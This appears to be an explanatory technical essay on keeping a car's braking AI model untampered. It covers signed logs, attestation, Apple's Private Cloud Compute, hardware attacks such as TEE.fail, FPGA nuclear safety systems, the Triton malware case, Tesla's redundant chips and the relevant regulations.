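The log is append-only, so its operator can add entries but can't change or remove one without leaving evidence. The operator arranges the entries in a Merkle tree and regularly signs the root hash. To show that an entry is in the log, the operator provides an inclusion proof, the set of hashes needed to calculate the root from that entry. For a log with a billion entries, the proof contains about 30 hashes, or 960 bytes. Another short proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries in the same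 order. The carmaker can include the inclusion proof and signed root in each update, so the car can check them without an internet connection.

A dishonest operator could show the cars a log containing a forged signature while showing the carmaker a log without it. Witnesses, independent parties that follow the log and countersign its root, make this harder. transparency.dev's *Hardening Witnesses with Confidential Computing* explains that a witness verifies that the log has only grown before countersigning. If the cars require countersignatures from three of five witnesses, any two groups of three share at least one witness, so the operator could get both versions countersigned only if at least one witness cheated or lost control of its key. A stolen witness key is hard to detect because witnesses don't keep a history of what they have signed.

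A company can also sign in the OpenSSF format with its own long-lived key or certificate, without entering the signature in such a log. A carmaker that wants the protection of a log has to insist that signatures be logged.

### How Nvidia signs its models

According to Nvidia's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*, the company has signed all of its own models in NGC, its online catalogue, since March 2025. But in a guide to its development practices, Nvidia calls signing every model an eventual goal, so customers should check each model for a signature. Nvidia signs a model just before publishing it, so the signature can't reveal changes made between training and signing.

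Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* tells customers to download the model, its signature and the certificate needed to verify it, all from NGC. An attacker who controlled NGC could replace all three with a matching set, and verification would succeed unless the customer already had the genuine certificate from another source. Signing therefore eliminates the risk of a distributor altering the model only if customers don't depend on the distributor for the certificate, although the Coalition for Secure AI claims that it eliminates the risk completely. A distributor could also withhold a new version and keep offering the old one.

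The steps verify a newly downloaded copy of the model, but the software that runs the model downloads a separate copy. Nvidia says this software automatically verifies checksums for the files it downloads. That should catch damaged files, but how well it protects against an attacker depends on who can change the reference checksums. A carmaker should verify the signature on the copy it will use.

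These steps use Nvidia's certificate and don't check a public log, so if someone stole Nvidia's signing key, a forged model could pass without leaving a public trace.

### From secure start-up to attestation

The program that verifies the signature must itself be trustworthy. In secure boot, the car's chip first runs read-only code that verifies the maker's signature on the next program. That program verifies the operating system, which verifies the braking model. If any signature is wrong, start-up stops.

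Secure boot protects the car but doesn't show anyone else what it has loaded. For that, the car needs a measured boot, in which each program hashes the next item before running it and sends the hash to a protected component, often a separate security chip. The component keeps a register that starts at zero. It combines each new hash with the register's current value, hashes the result and stores that as the new value:

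new value = hash(old value, hash of the next item)

If an attacker replaces the operating system, the genuine program that runs before it still adds the altered system's hash to the register. The altered system can report a false hash for the braking model, but it can't remove its own hash. To reach the correct final value, the attacker would have to find a different input with the same hash, which is infeasible with SHA-256.

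An outsider can then request an attestation by sending the component a random number. The component signs that number together with the register's value, using a private key that never leaves the component. The random number prevents an attacker from reusing an old reply. The outsider verifies the signature and compares the value with the one expected for the approved software and model.

In a car, the small computer that controls the brakes would be a better outsider than the maker's server, because it doesn't need an internet connection and can ignore commands from a braking computer that fails the check. It must also verify that later commands come from the computer that passed. Otherwise, an attacker could forward the request to an untouched computer and return that computer's valid reply. The attestation should therefore include a key created at start-up, and each braking command should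 have an authentication code made with that key. These codes would take only a tiny part of the 10 ms cycle, because the slower attestation happens once.

Like any load-time check, attestation doesn't detect later changes in memory. *A Confidential Computing Transparency Framework for a Comprehensive Trust Chain* (2024) points out that the intended software may also contain security flaws or backdoors, which a correct attestation won't reveal.

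### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

A ledger shows that someone recorded a hash, when they recorded it, and that the record hasn't changed. It shows which model a device is running only if attestation connects the device to the record. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, a service for AI requests too demanding for a phone, uses attestation this way.

Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service in which each server uses secure boot and a separate security processor loads a signed list of the programs the server may run. Nobody can add to the list while the server is running, and the model files have the same integrity protection as the code. Apple records the hashes of each software release in a public append-only log. Before sending a request, the user's device obtains the servers' attestations and encrypts the request so that only servers running a logged release can read it.

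If Apple or an intruder installed an unlogged release, users' devices would not send data to it. A carmaker could similarly program the brake controller to accept commands only from a computer whose attested model is in the log.

Outsiders can check the consistency of Apple's log, download each release and run it on a Mac, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. But Apple allows itself up to 90 days to publish the software after logging it, so a harmful release could be in use for that long before anyone outside could examine it. That delay would be too long for braking software, which an independent tester should examine before installation.

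Attestation also depends on genuine hardware. Apple takes high-resolution images of a server's components before sealing it, and several teams check the server again when it reaches the data centre, with an outside observer present. Apple then issues a certificate for keys inside the server's security processor. Apple's *Management's Report of Its Assertions on the Effectiveness of Its Controls* (2026) covers the server setup system from May 2025 to April 2026 and includes a report by the accounting firm Ernst & Young. The assurance that the hardware is genuine rests on inspections and audits, which a phone can't verify mathematically.

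In 2026, Apple extended the service to Google's data centres, where it uses Intel processors and Nvidia GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes an append-only ledger of all the hardware in use there. For components that could leak user data if compromised, the attestation relies on at least two roots of trust from different companies, so a fault in one company's security chip should not be enough to pass off a false server as genuine. Apple said it would introduce the full set of protections gradually over a summer preview, so the first users may not have had all of them.

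These are Apple's own accounts of its design, which is meant to protect privacy rather than ensure safety. They are still good evidence that ordinary devices can check a log and an attestation before they trust a computer.

### What a blockchain adds

A blockchain is also an append-only record. Each block of entries contains the hash of the block before it, so changing an old entry would change every later hash. The main difference is that many computers, called nodes, keep copies and follow an agreed procedure for adding the next block.

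| Record | Who can add entries | Whom its users have to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Signed log with witnesses | The log's operator | Enough witnesses to expose conflicting versions |
| Private blockchain | Approved members | Enough members to outvote dishonest ones |
| Public blockchain | Anyone who pays the fee | Those who control most of its computing power or deposited money |

Shared control is useful when the participants don't trust any one operator. For example, if someone tries to spend the same digital coin twice, the nodes have to agree on which payment came first. Model approvals rarely create this problem, because only the carmaker can approve its models and signed version numbers show which model is newer.

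A blockchain can also prevent a single operator from refusing an entry or shutting down the record. That could matter after a crash, if the carmaker wanted old approvals to disappear. But a regulator and an insurer could keep copies of a signed log and act as its witnesses, which would give most of the same protection with a much simpler system. A blockchain makes more sense if several rival companies must write to the same record and none will accept another as its operator.

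### A patent that ties decisions to a ledger

IBM holds US patent 11,139,980 for a system that records a model's decisions only if the model's hash matches a ledger entry. *Immutably storing computational determinations using distributed ledgers* (Herrin, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) describes versions with two blockchains, one for models and one for decisions. It mainly addresses uses such as loan approvals, where an auditor may later ask which model refused an applicant.

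In their main example, the system works as follows:

1. Before the company uses a model, the system stores a copy and its hash on the first blockchain.
2. When the model in use makes a decision, the production software hashes it and sends the hash with the input and output.
3. If that hash matches the stored one, the system records the decision on the second blockchain.
4. The user receives the result only after this record exists.

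The production software reports its own hash, so an attacker who controls it could run a different model and report the approved one's hash. Herrin and colleagues also describe a stricter version that verifies each result using the stored model and the recorded input. This would expose a substitute model whenever its answer differed from the approved one's, unless the attacker had also falsified the input.

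The patent's worked example is a program that recognises cats, hashed with MD5. An ordinary computer can create two files with the same MD5 hash in seconds, so a dishonest supplier could prepare two programs with the same hash and swap one for the other. The example also hashes only the compiled program and keeps the confidence threshold as a separate setting, which an attacker could change without affecting the hash. The patent allows for stronger hash functions and for hashing the settings too, so an engineer could avoid both problems.

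The choice of nodes matters more, because the patent permits a single company to control all of them. That company could rewrite every copy and recalculate the later hashes, and an outsider with no earlier copy could not detect the change.

The patent gives no measurements of delay. If the nodes took one second to agree, a car at 100 km/h would travel 28 metres before it received permission to brake. On Bitcoin, which adds a block about every ten minutes, it would travel nearly 17 km. The car would have to brake first and record the decision later, so the ledger could help investigators but could not stop a tampered model from acting. Storing every input would also take 36 GB per hour for each car, assuming a hundred pictures a second at 100 KB each.

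Signing the decisions in the car and logging one hash of them every few minutes would be cheaper. An Internet-Draft by Sharif, which is not an approved standard, proposes tying a signing key to a particular deployed model and using it to sign each output. The signature would be useful evidence if attestation showed that only the approved model could use the key. Otherwise, an attacker who controlled the computer could use the same key to sign another model's decisions.

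### Physical attacks on attestation

Large processors can run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area meant to keep the program's data safe even from the computer's owner. These environments can also produce attestations. In 2025, researchers published three attacks on them, WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail, which all place a device between the processor and its memory.

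WireTap and Battering RAM targeted Intel servers with DDR4 memory. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) describes the TEE.fail attack as an extension of WireTap to newer DDR5 servers. WireTap and TEE.fail only read encrypted data as it passes to and from memory. Battering RAM also lets an attacker write to protected memory, according to Intel, so it threatens integrity directly.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extracted a secret attestation key from an Intel server whose security status was fully up to date. They needed physical access to the server and control of its operating system. Their equipment cost less than $1,000, compared with about $170,000 for an earlier set-up of this kind. With the key, they could sign false reports for computers that had no protection. They also used a genuine reply from another machine to pass Nvidia's GPU attestation while running the work outside any protected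 environment.

The attack works because the processor always encrypts the same data at the same memory location in the same way, which lets an observer recognise repeated values. Older protected environments on personal computers avoided this and also detected altered or replayed data, but they could protect only 512 MB. Intel dropped those features to support up to 1 TB. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the encryption on existing processors with an update.

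Intel replied that its technology is still not meant to prevent such physical attacks. AMD takes the same position in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) and says it plans no mitigation. This position is defensible for a guarded data centre. But some blockchain services accept any computer with a valid attestation, including one in a stranger's home, and Chuang and colleagues showed that several such services were vulnerable. They report that some services now check a machine's location or are preparing lists of approved processors.

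Apple's extension to Google's data centres relies partly on the Intel technology that TEE.fail broke. A stolen Intel key alone should not be enough to impersonate one of its servers, because Apple also keeps a ledger of approved hardware and uses a second root of trust for the most sensitive components.

A car is more like the computer in the stranger's home, since its owner, a thief or a mechanic can spend hours with it. A braking chip that keeps its weights and keys in on-chip memory has no external memory connection for an attacker to monitor, although other physical attacks might still extract a key. The carmaker can limit the damage from an extracted key by giving each chip its own key and having the brake controller accept only the chip fitted to that car.

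### Attesting a hardwired model

Measured boot can't record a hardwired model in the usual way because the car never loads the weights from a file. The chip could report a stored hash, but that would prove nothing about its wiring, since a factory could change the wires without changing the hash. Attestation can still cover everything around the chip that software can change, including the code that prepares the images, any adapter weights and the program that passes on the braking command.

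A signature can also identify the chip. The maker could put a private key in each chip, inspect it, and record its public key and serial number in a log, much as Apple does with its servers. The brake controller would send the chip a random number and verify the chip's signature on it. This would expose a counterfeit module, as long as nobody had extracted a genuine chip's key. But it would prove only that the chip is in the log, and the weights could still be wrong if the inspection missed a mistake.

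The maker can test the weights by giving the chip inputs and comparing the outputs with those of the approved model. Suppose one layer has a single wrong weight. The maker sets each of the layer's inputs randomly to 0 or 1 and reads the totals before the chip rounds them or passes them to the next layer. The wrong weight changes a total only if its input is 1, so the test has a one in two chance of finding the error.

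Each random test has at least a one-half chance of catching a wrong layer, however many of its weights are wrong. With all the other inputs fixed, switching an input that has a wrong weight between 0 and 1 changes the error in the total, so the error can be zero for at most one of the two settings. Twenty independent tests would therefore miss a wrong layer less than once in a million times, and they would take far less time than measuring each weight.

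The chip would need a test mode that exposes these totals, and a thief could use the same mode to copy the weights. Setting one input to 1 and the rest to 0 reveals every weight attached to that input. The maker could disable the mode after the factory test or require a secret key to use it. Disabling it would prevent the car from repeating the test at start-up, but hardwired weights are unlikely to change after the chip leaves the factory.

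A counterfeit chip with the right weights in rewritable memory would pass these tests, so the car must also verify the chip's key. A hardware Trojan that stays inactive until triggered could pass both checks.

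## Safety systems in service: practice, incidents and rules

Nuclear engineers have spent about two decades moving some safety decisions out of software and into dedicated chips. A reactor's protection system compares readings such as temperature and pressure with fixed limits and shuts the reactor down if a reading crosses its limit. Engineers wrote every rule in this logic rather than using machine learning, so an inspector can read the rules and work out what the system will do, which nobody can do with a million trained weights. But regulators still had to decide what evidence to accept for a chip that replaces software, and a carmaker with a hardwired braking model would face some of the same questions.

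### Reactor protection on FPGAs

In *The current state of FPGA technology in the nuclear domain*, a 2012 report from the Finnish research centre VTT, Ranta writes that nuclear plants needed to replace ageing equipment and that processors running software seemed too complex to evaluate for safety.

The International Atomic Energy Agency's 2016 guide, *Application of Field Programmable Gate Arrays in Instrumentation and Control Systems*, explains how a processor complicates a simple safety function. Comparing a temperature with a limit is simple, but on a processor the comparison shares memory with an operating system, communications and self-diagnosis, so someone has to show that none of these can disturb it. On an FPGA, the designer can give the comparison its own part of the circuit, with wires that carry signals to the diagnostics but none that carry signals back.

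FPGAs also respond faster and have less for an attacker to exploit. A plant can use antifuse FPGAs, whose connections are permanent once programmed, or rewritable ones that can be reprogrammed only with physical access. The IAEA points out that this turns a cybersecurity problem into one of physical security, which a nuclear plant has to provide anyway. A carmaker can't assume that a car parked in the street is physically secure.

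An antifuse FPGA would let a carmaker buy standard chips and permanently program the weights itself, without giving its model to a chip factory. However, these chips are generally small, and even a network of 16,384 weights was too large for the rewritable FPGA in Li's test. Correcting the model would also mean replacing the chip. The IAEA advises nuclear plants that use antifuse chips to allow for such replacements when deciding how many spares to keep.

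By the time of the guide, Ukraine had FPGA-based safety systems at all its nuclear plants. The supplier, Radiy, had installed 30 systems that shut reactors down and 18 that start emergency equipment. In 2009, the Wolf Creek plant in the United States replaced the controls that close its main steam and feedwater lines. The French operator EDF was fitting FPGA-based rod controls to 34 reactors, although it did not class the controls as safety systems.

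EDF also built an FPGA copy of the Motorola 6800, a processor from the 1970s, so it could keep using approved protection software after the original chips became unavailable. Such a copy still runs the safety logic as a program from memory. An FPGA makes that logic harder to change only if the logic itself is built into the circuit.

### What nuclear regulators ask for

Some early suppliers expected regulators to treat an FPGA as plain hardware and not review its development. Regulators wanted that review because engineers describe the circuit in code, which software tools turn into a bitstream. A faulty tool could put the same error into every redundant copy of a system. The IAEA reports that suppliers usually address this by independently checking each tool's output, since tool vendors rarely supply enough evidence to qualify the tool itself. A carmaker could check a hardwired model the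 same way, by extracting the weights from the finished chip layout and comparing them with the approved file.

Regulators have also produced guidance. *Review Guidelines for Field-Programmable Gate Arrays in Nuclear Power Plant Safety Systems* (Bobrek, Bouldin and colleagues, 2010) compiles safe design practices for reviewers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In Canada, McNelles, Zeng and Renganathan worked out how FPGA-based safety systems could fail and used the results as guidelines for reviews. The NRC has since run HARDENS, a project that built a demonstration shutdown system with FPGAs and publicly available design tools.

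Complete testing of a circuit with 20 on-off inputs and no memory covers about a million combinations, which takes under 18 minutes at a thousand a second. Adding 20 bits of internal memory raises the number to about a trillion, which would take about 35 years. According to the IAEA, nobody had won approval through complete testing, because regulators and suppliers disagreed about what it had to include.

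A braking model cannot be tested on every possible picture. Even at 32 × 32 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, there are 2^8192 possible pictures. The maker can verify that the chip contains the approved weights, but it can only estimate how well those weights work by testing a sample of pictures. Nuclear experience is relevant to verifying the weights but gives little help in estimating how well they work.

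The IAEA also warns about hidden faults. A processor uses most of its circuitry all the time, so a broken part usually shows up quickly. But parts of a protection FPGA may do nothing until an emergency, so a fault there could go unnoticed until the reactor needs to shut down. One remedy is a brief test mode in which the chip blocks its normal outputs, processes made-up inputs, and compares the results with the expected ones.

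This would be less of a problem for a braking chip's arithmetic circuits, which process every picture. But the circuit that sends the brake command might stay idle for months, so the car should test it at start-up.

Majority voting among three copies can hide faults too. If the circuit doesn't report disagreements, one copy can fail unnoticed, and a second failure then defeats the vote. Design software may also delete the extra copies because they look redundant, so the engineer has to check that all three remain in the finished layout.

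A copy also has the same design mistakes as the original. Radiy's shutdown systems in Ukraine therefore pair a primary system with a second one that uses FPGAs from a different manufacturer. Regulators disagree about how different two systems have to be. Some accept two different software systems, while others require the second system to use only hardwired circuits.

After any change, the supplier has to repeat every affected stage of development and verification, and in many cases the regulator has to approve the system again. Even a small edit, such as replacing an AND with an OR, may lead the design software to simplify the logic differently and lay out the whole chip in a new way. Changing one weight built into an FPGA's circuit could do the same, so engineers would have to check the timing again. If the weights are in on-chip memory, changing them doesn't alter the circuit or its timing.

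The guide also warns that a faster replacement may react to brief electrical noise that the old module was too slow to detect. Similarly, a carmaker that fits a faster braking chip should still require several decisions to agree before the car brakes.

### Triton

In June and August 2017, attackers used malware called Triton against the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East, according to the FBI's *TRITON Malware Remains Threat to Global Critical Infrastructure Industrial Control Systems (ICS)* (2022). The controllers, Tricons made by Schneider Electric, shut the plant down when conditions become dangerous but do not otherwise run it. The US government attributes the malware to a research institute controlled by the Russian government.

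The US cybersecurity agency CISA analysed the malware, which it calls HatMan. CISA's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2019) describes how it works:

1. The attackers take over a computer on the safety network and send the controller a new program. The controller's protocol requires no authentication.
2. The program exploits a flaw in the controller to gain full privileges.
3. It copies malicious code into the memory that holds the running firmware, the controller's built-in software.
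4. It alters the check that compares this memory with the permanent copy of the firmware.
5. It redirects one of the controller's normal network commands to the malicious code. The attackers' computer then replaces the program with an empty one.

From then on, the attackers could read and change the controller's memory and run any code they chose. They could have stopped the controller from shutting the plant down in an emergency. That alone would not have caused an accident, just as disabling a car's braking model causes no crash while the road is clear. CISA thinks it likely that the attackers had developed a separate tool to disrupt the plant itself.

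ICS-CERT's *MAR-17-352-01 HatMan* (2017), an earlier version of the analysis, points out that the permanent copy of the firmware was in memory that can't be rewritten. A full reset would therefore have removed the malware. A car that reloads its model at every start would also lose a change made only in working memory, but an industrial controller may run for months without a restart.

Each controller has a physical key switch. In the RUN or REMOTE position, it blocks new programs, so the attackers needed it in PROGRAM. GCVE's *ICSA-18-107-02*, a copy of a government advisory, lists the same requirement. Trend Micro's *TRITON Wielding Its Trident* reports that the switch was in program mode during the attack and that the safety system was connected to the plant's operations network, against standard practice. If staff had left the key in RUN, the attack would have failed at the first step.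 Turning it back afterwards would not have helped, because the malicious code responded in every position.

A car could have a similar switch that allows new weights only while a mechanic is present. This would stop a remote attacker from installing a model, but also prevent the maker from sending urgent repairs remotely. Plants face a milder version of this conflict. ICS-CERT notes that some have to reprogram their safety systems fairly often, so they can rarely leave the key in RUN permanently.

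The plant's staff discovered the malware because it had bugs. Several controllers detected an anomaly and put the plant into a safe state, and investigators then found the cause. By then, the attackers had used Triton twice in about two months. Even after the August attack, they broke into a file server to learn how the plant had responded.

Triconex systems already had a run-time check. According to MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attack methods, the systems continuously compute checksums of their firmware and programs. The check failed because it ran on the processor that the attackers had taken over. A separate chip that could read the controller's memory but accepted no commands from the controller would probably have found the altered firmware.

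If the controller had made its safety decisions directly in a fixed circuit, the attackers would have had no working copy to alter. Storing the logic in read-only memory was not enough, because the processor ran it from a copy that could be rewritten. A braking model that a car copies from read-only memory into DRAM would have the same weakness. Even with a hardwired controller, an attacker can still change the temperature limits if the controller reads them from ordinary memory.

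Signatures might only have slowed the attackers down. Later Triconex controllers verify a signature on each program, but CISA warns that the signing credentials are on the workstation engineers use for programming, so an attacker who controls that workstation can sign a malicious program. A carmaker should therefore keep its signing key out of workshops and give mechanics only files it has already signed.

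Schneider Electric released a corrected version in June 2018, but an update protects a device only after its owner installs it. In March 2022, the FBI warned that plants were still using older, vulnerable controllers.

### Two chips in Tesla's driving computer

Tesla's 2019 driving computer also checks its decisions while it runs, but it does so by comparing two separate chips. It runs learned models that interpret camera pictures and help drive the car. In slides for the Hot Chips conference, Bannon, Venkataramanan and colleagues at Tesla describe a board with two redundant chips, redundant power supplies and cameras with overlapping views.

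Each chip has two neural-network accelerators, each with 9,216 multipliers and 32 MB of on-chip memory. The designers aimed to keep about 80% of the multipliers busy. At that rate and a clock speed of 2 GHz, one accelerator would do the braking model's 500 million multiplications in about 34 microseconds. A real model might keep fewer multipliers busy, but it would still finish well within 10 ms. Tesla's chip reaches this speed even though software can replace its weights.

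The slides list security as a goal but give no details. WikiChip's *FSD Chip*, an encyclopedia entry that draws on Tesla's presentations and correspondence with the company, reports that the chip is designed to run only code signed by Tesla. Tesla's tools also compute a CRC when they prepare a network for the chip. The car loads the network at start-up and keeps it in memory while the chip has power. The entry doesn't mention computing the CRC again during a drive.

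The second chip can help catch errors that arise after start-up. Each chip has its own memory and operating system and makes its own plan for what the car should do next. Pete Bannon of Tesla told reporters that the chips exchange plans and act on them if the plans agree, according to VentureBeat's *Tesla claims its latest self driving chip is six times more powerful*. WikiChip adds that the final comparison happens on a lockstep processor, whose two cores run the same instructions and check each other.

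If a particle strike changes one chip's weights enough to alter its plan, the two chips' plans will differ and the processor can stop the car from acting on the wrong one. An attacker using memory faults would have to corrupt both chips in a way that produces the same wrong plan. But comparing the plans can't detect a problem that both chips share, such as a harmful model that Tesla itself has signed or a mistake the model makes about an overturned lorry.

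Elon Musk claimed that any part of the computer could fail and the car would keep driving. That is plausible if one chip stops completely, since the other can take over. If both chips keep running and disagree, the car needs other evidence of which one is wrong, such as a failed memory check on one chip, or it has to fall back on the driver.

Tesla designed the board to fit the slot of the previous one and began installing the new computer in employees' cars in December 2018. A maker can therefore replace chips in the field if it plans for this. New software reaches cars much faster. In February 2023, Tesla recalled about 363,000 US cars because their driving software could behave unsafely at junctions, and it delivered the repair as a software update.

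### Loading software onto an aircraft

ARINC 665, an aviation industry standard, gives airlines a way to check that new software reaches an aircraft computer undamaged. The supplier delivers the software as a package called a load, with a header that lists every file with its length and a 16-bit CRC. A 32-bit CRC covers the header and all the files together, so it can reveal a missing file or a mixture of files from two versions.

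The receiving computer recalculates the CRCs and refuses the load if they don't match. The header also names the intended hardware, which helps prevent a mechanic from installing the load on the wrong computer. Afterwards, the mechanic reads the part number back from the aircraft and compares it with the one in the maintenance records. This comparison matters because an intact copy of the wrong version would pass the CRC check.

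This procedure would suit installing a braking model in a workshop, with the weights, preparation code and settings in one load. Because CRCs guard only against accidental corruption, a companion document, ARINC 835, covers digital signatures for loads. Neither CRCs nor signatures protect the working copy during a flight.

The same process can undo a bad update. After the Airbus recall of November 2025, airlines fixed most of the affected aircraft by installing an earlier version of the flight-control software, while some older aircraft needed new hardware. If the aircraft's computers had refused every older version to guard against replay attacks, airlines would have had to wait for the supplier to reissue the old software under a new version number.

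### What the rules require

Rules for cars and medical devices set goals for preventing tampering and handling faults, and leave makers to show how their designs meet them. The rules rarely mention hashes or types of chip.

UN Regulation 155 covers cybersecurity in road vehicles and applies in the many countries that use UN vehicle rules, though not in the United States. A carmaker needs a certified process for managing attacks throughout a vehicle's life. The regulation lists threats the carmaker must consider, including manipulated software and falsified settings for key functions such as the brakes. The braking model's 0.8 threshold is a setting of this kind. The carmaker must also monitor vehicles in use and deal with vulnerabilities within a reasonable time, but the remedy doesn't have to be a software update.

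UN Regulation 156 covers software updates. Carmakers must protect the authenticity and integrity of each update, and keep records that identify every approved version and make it possible to validate it. If a wireless update fails, the car must return to the previous version or enter a safe state. The regulation applies only to vehicles that permit software updates, so it does not require every part to be updatable. A car with a hardwired braking chip would almost certainly contain other software that the regulation covers.

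The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is more demanding about repairs. Since 2023, US law has required makers of internet-capable medical devices to provide updates and patches for security vulnerabilities, as soon as possible for critical ones. The FDA's non-binding cybersecurity guidance recommends that devices verify the authenticity and integrity of their software, and advises makers not to use CRCs as a security measure. An aircraft-style load check would therefore not be enough for a connected medical device.

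Another FDA guidance document covers planned changes to AI models. A device maker can describe in its application the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. If the FDA authorises this plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application for each one. Nuclear suppliers, by contrast, generally have to return to the regulator after a change. The plan is optional, and it is much less useful to a maker that has to replace a chip for each change.

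Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure. They must resist attempts by outsiders to alter their use, output or performance, and the maker must address poisoned training data and adversarial examples where appropriate. Hardwiring a model into a chip doesn't help with either of those two problems. The article also lists backup systems as one way to cope with faults.

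The Act doesn't specifically require software updates. Under Article 20, a provider whose system breaks the rules has to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, so a maker could recall a faulty chip. In July 2026, an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 15 doesn't apply directly to cars, because the Act leaves them to vehicle law, but the European Commission has to take the article into account when it writes new vehicle rules.

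| Rule | Integrity protection | Ability to update | A route for a hardwired model |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Required according to risk; no method prescribed | Must deal with vulnerabilities, by any suitable means | Protect the settings and surrounding software; plan chip replacement |
| UN Regulation 156 | Required for updates and version records | Not required; regulated where it exists | Record the chip as hardware; apply the rule to the other software |
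| US law and FDA cybersecurity guidance | Recommended in detail by the guidance | Required by law for connected devices | Keep the surrounding software updatable; show how to repair the model |
| FDA guidance on planned changes | Testing of each planned change | Optional | Little benefit; changes need new chips |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Resistance to tampering; no method prescribed | Not specifically required; Article 20 requires correction, withdrawal, disabling or recall | Test for poisoning before manufacture; prepare for a recall |

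A maker could satisfy any of these rules more easily if it hardwired only a small, stable model and kept the rest of the device updatable. A connected medical device is a harder case when the vulnerability is in the model itself. Suppose a sticker on a patient's skin makes a scanner with a hardwired model miss tumours. A software update that rejects images containing the sticker might count as a patch. If no such filter worked, the maker would have to disable the scanner or replace its chips, and it is uncertain whether the FDA would accept that as the maker's only plan.

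### What the record leaves out

Triton was discovered because it had bugs. Without them, it might have stayed in the controllers unnoticed. The lack of reported attacks on braking models is therefore weak evidence that nobody has tried one. After a crash, investigators might blame fog or the driver, and restarting the car could erase an altered copy of the weights. Logging failed integrity checks in separate, protected memory would give investigators something to examine.

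The nuclear record is also too short to establish how rarely these systems fail. If all 30 Ukrainian shutdown systems had run for 11 years without a dangerous failure, they would have accumulated 330 years of operation. Even if each system failed dangerously once every 110 years on average, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no such failures in that time. The real total was lower, because Radiy installed the systems over those 11 years. The IAEA considered the industry's experience too limited to support reliability figures.

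Few hardwired neural networks are in service, so there is hardly any field experience with them. The best-known one, Taalas's HC1, runs a chatbot. To compare how often hardwired and rewritable braking models fail or are tampered with, researchers would need large fleets of cars with each type and a way to detect the failures that nobody now reports.
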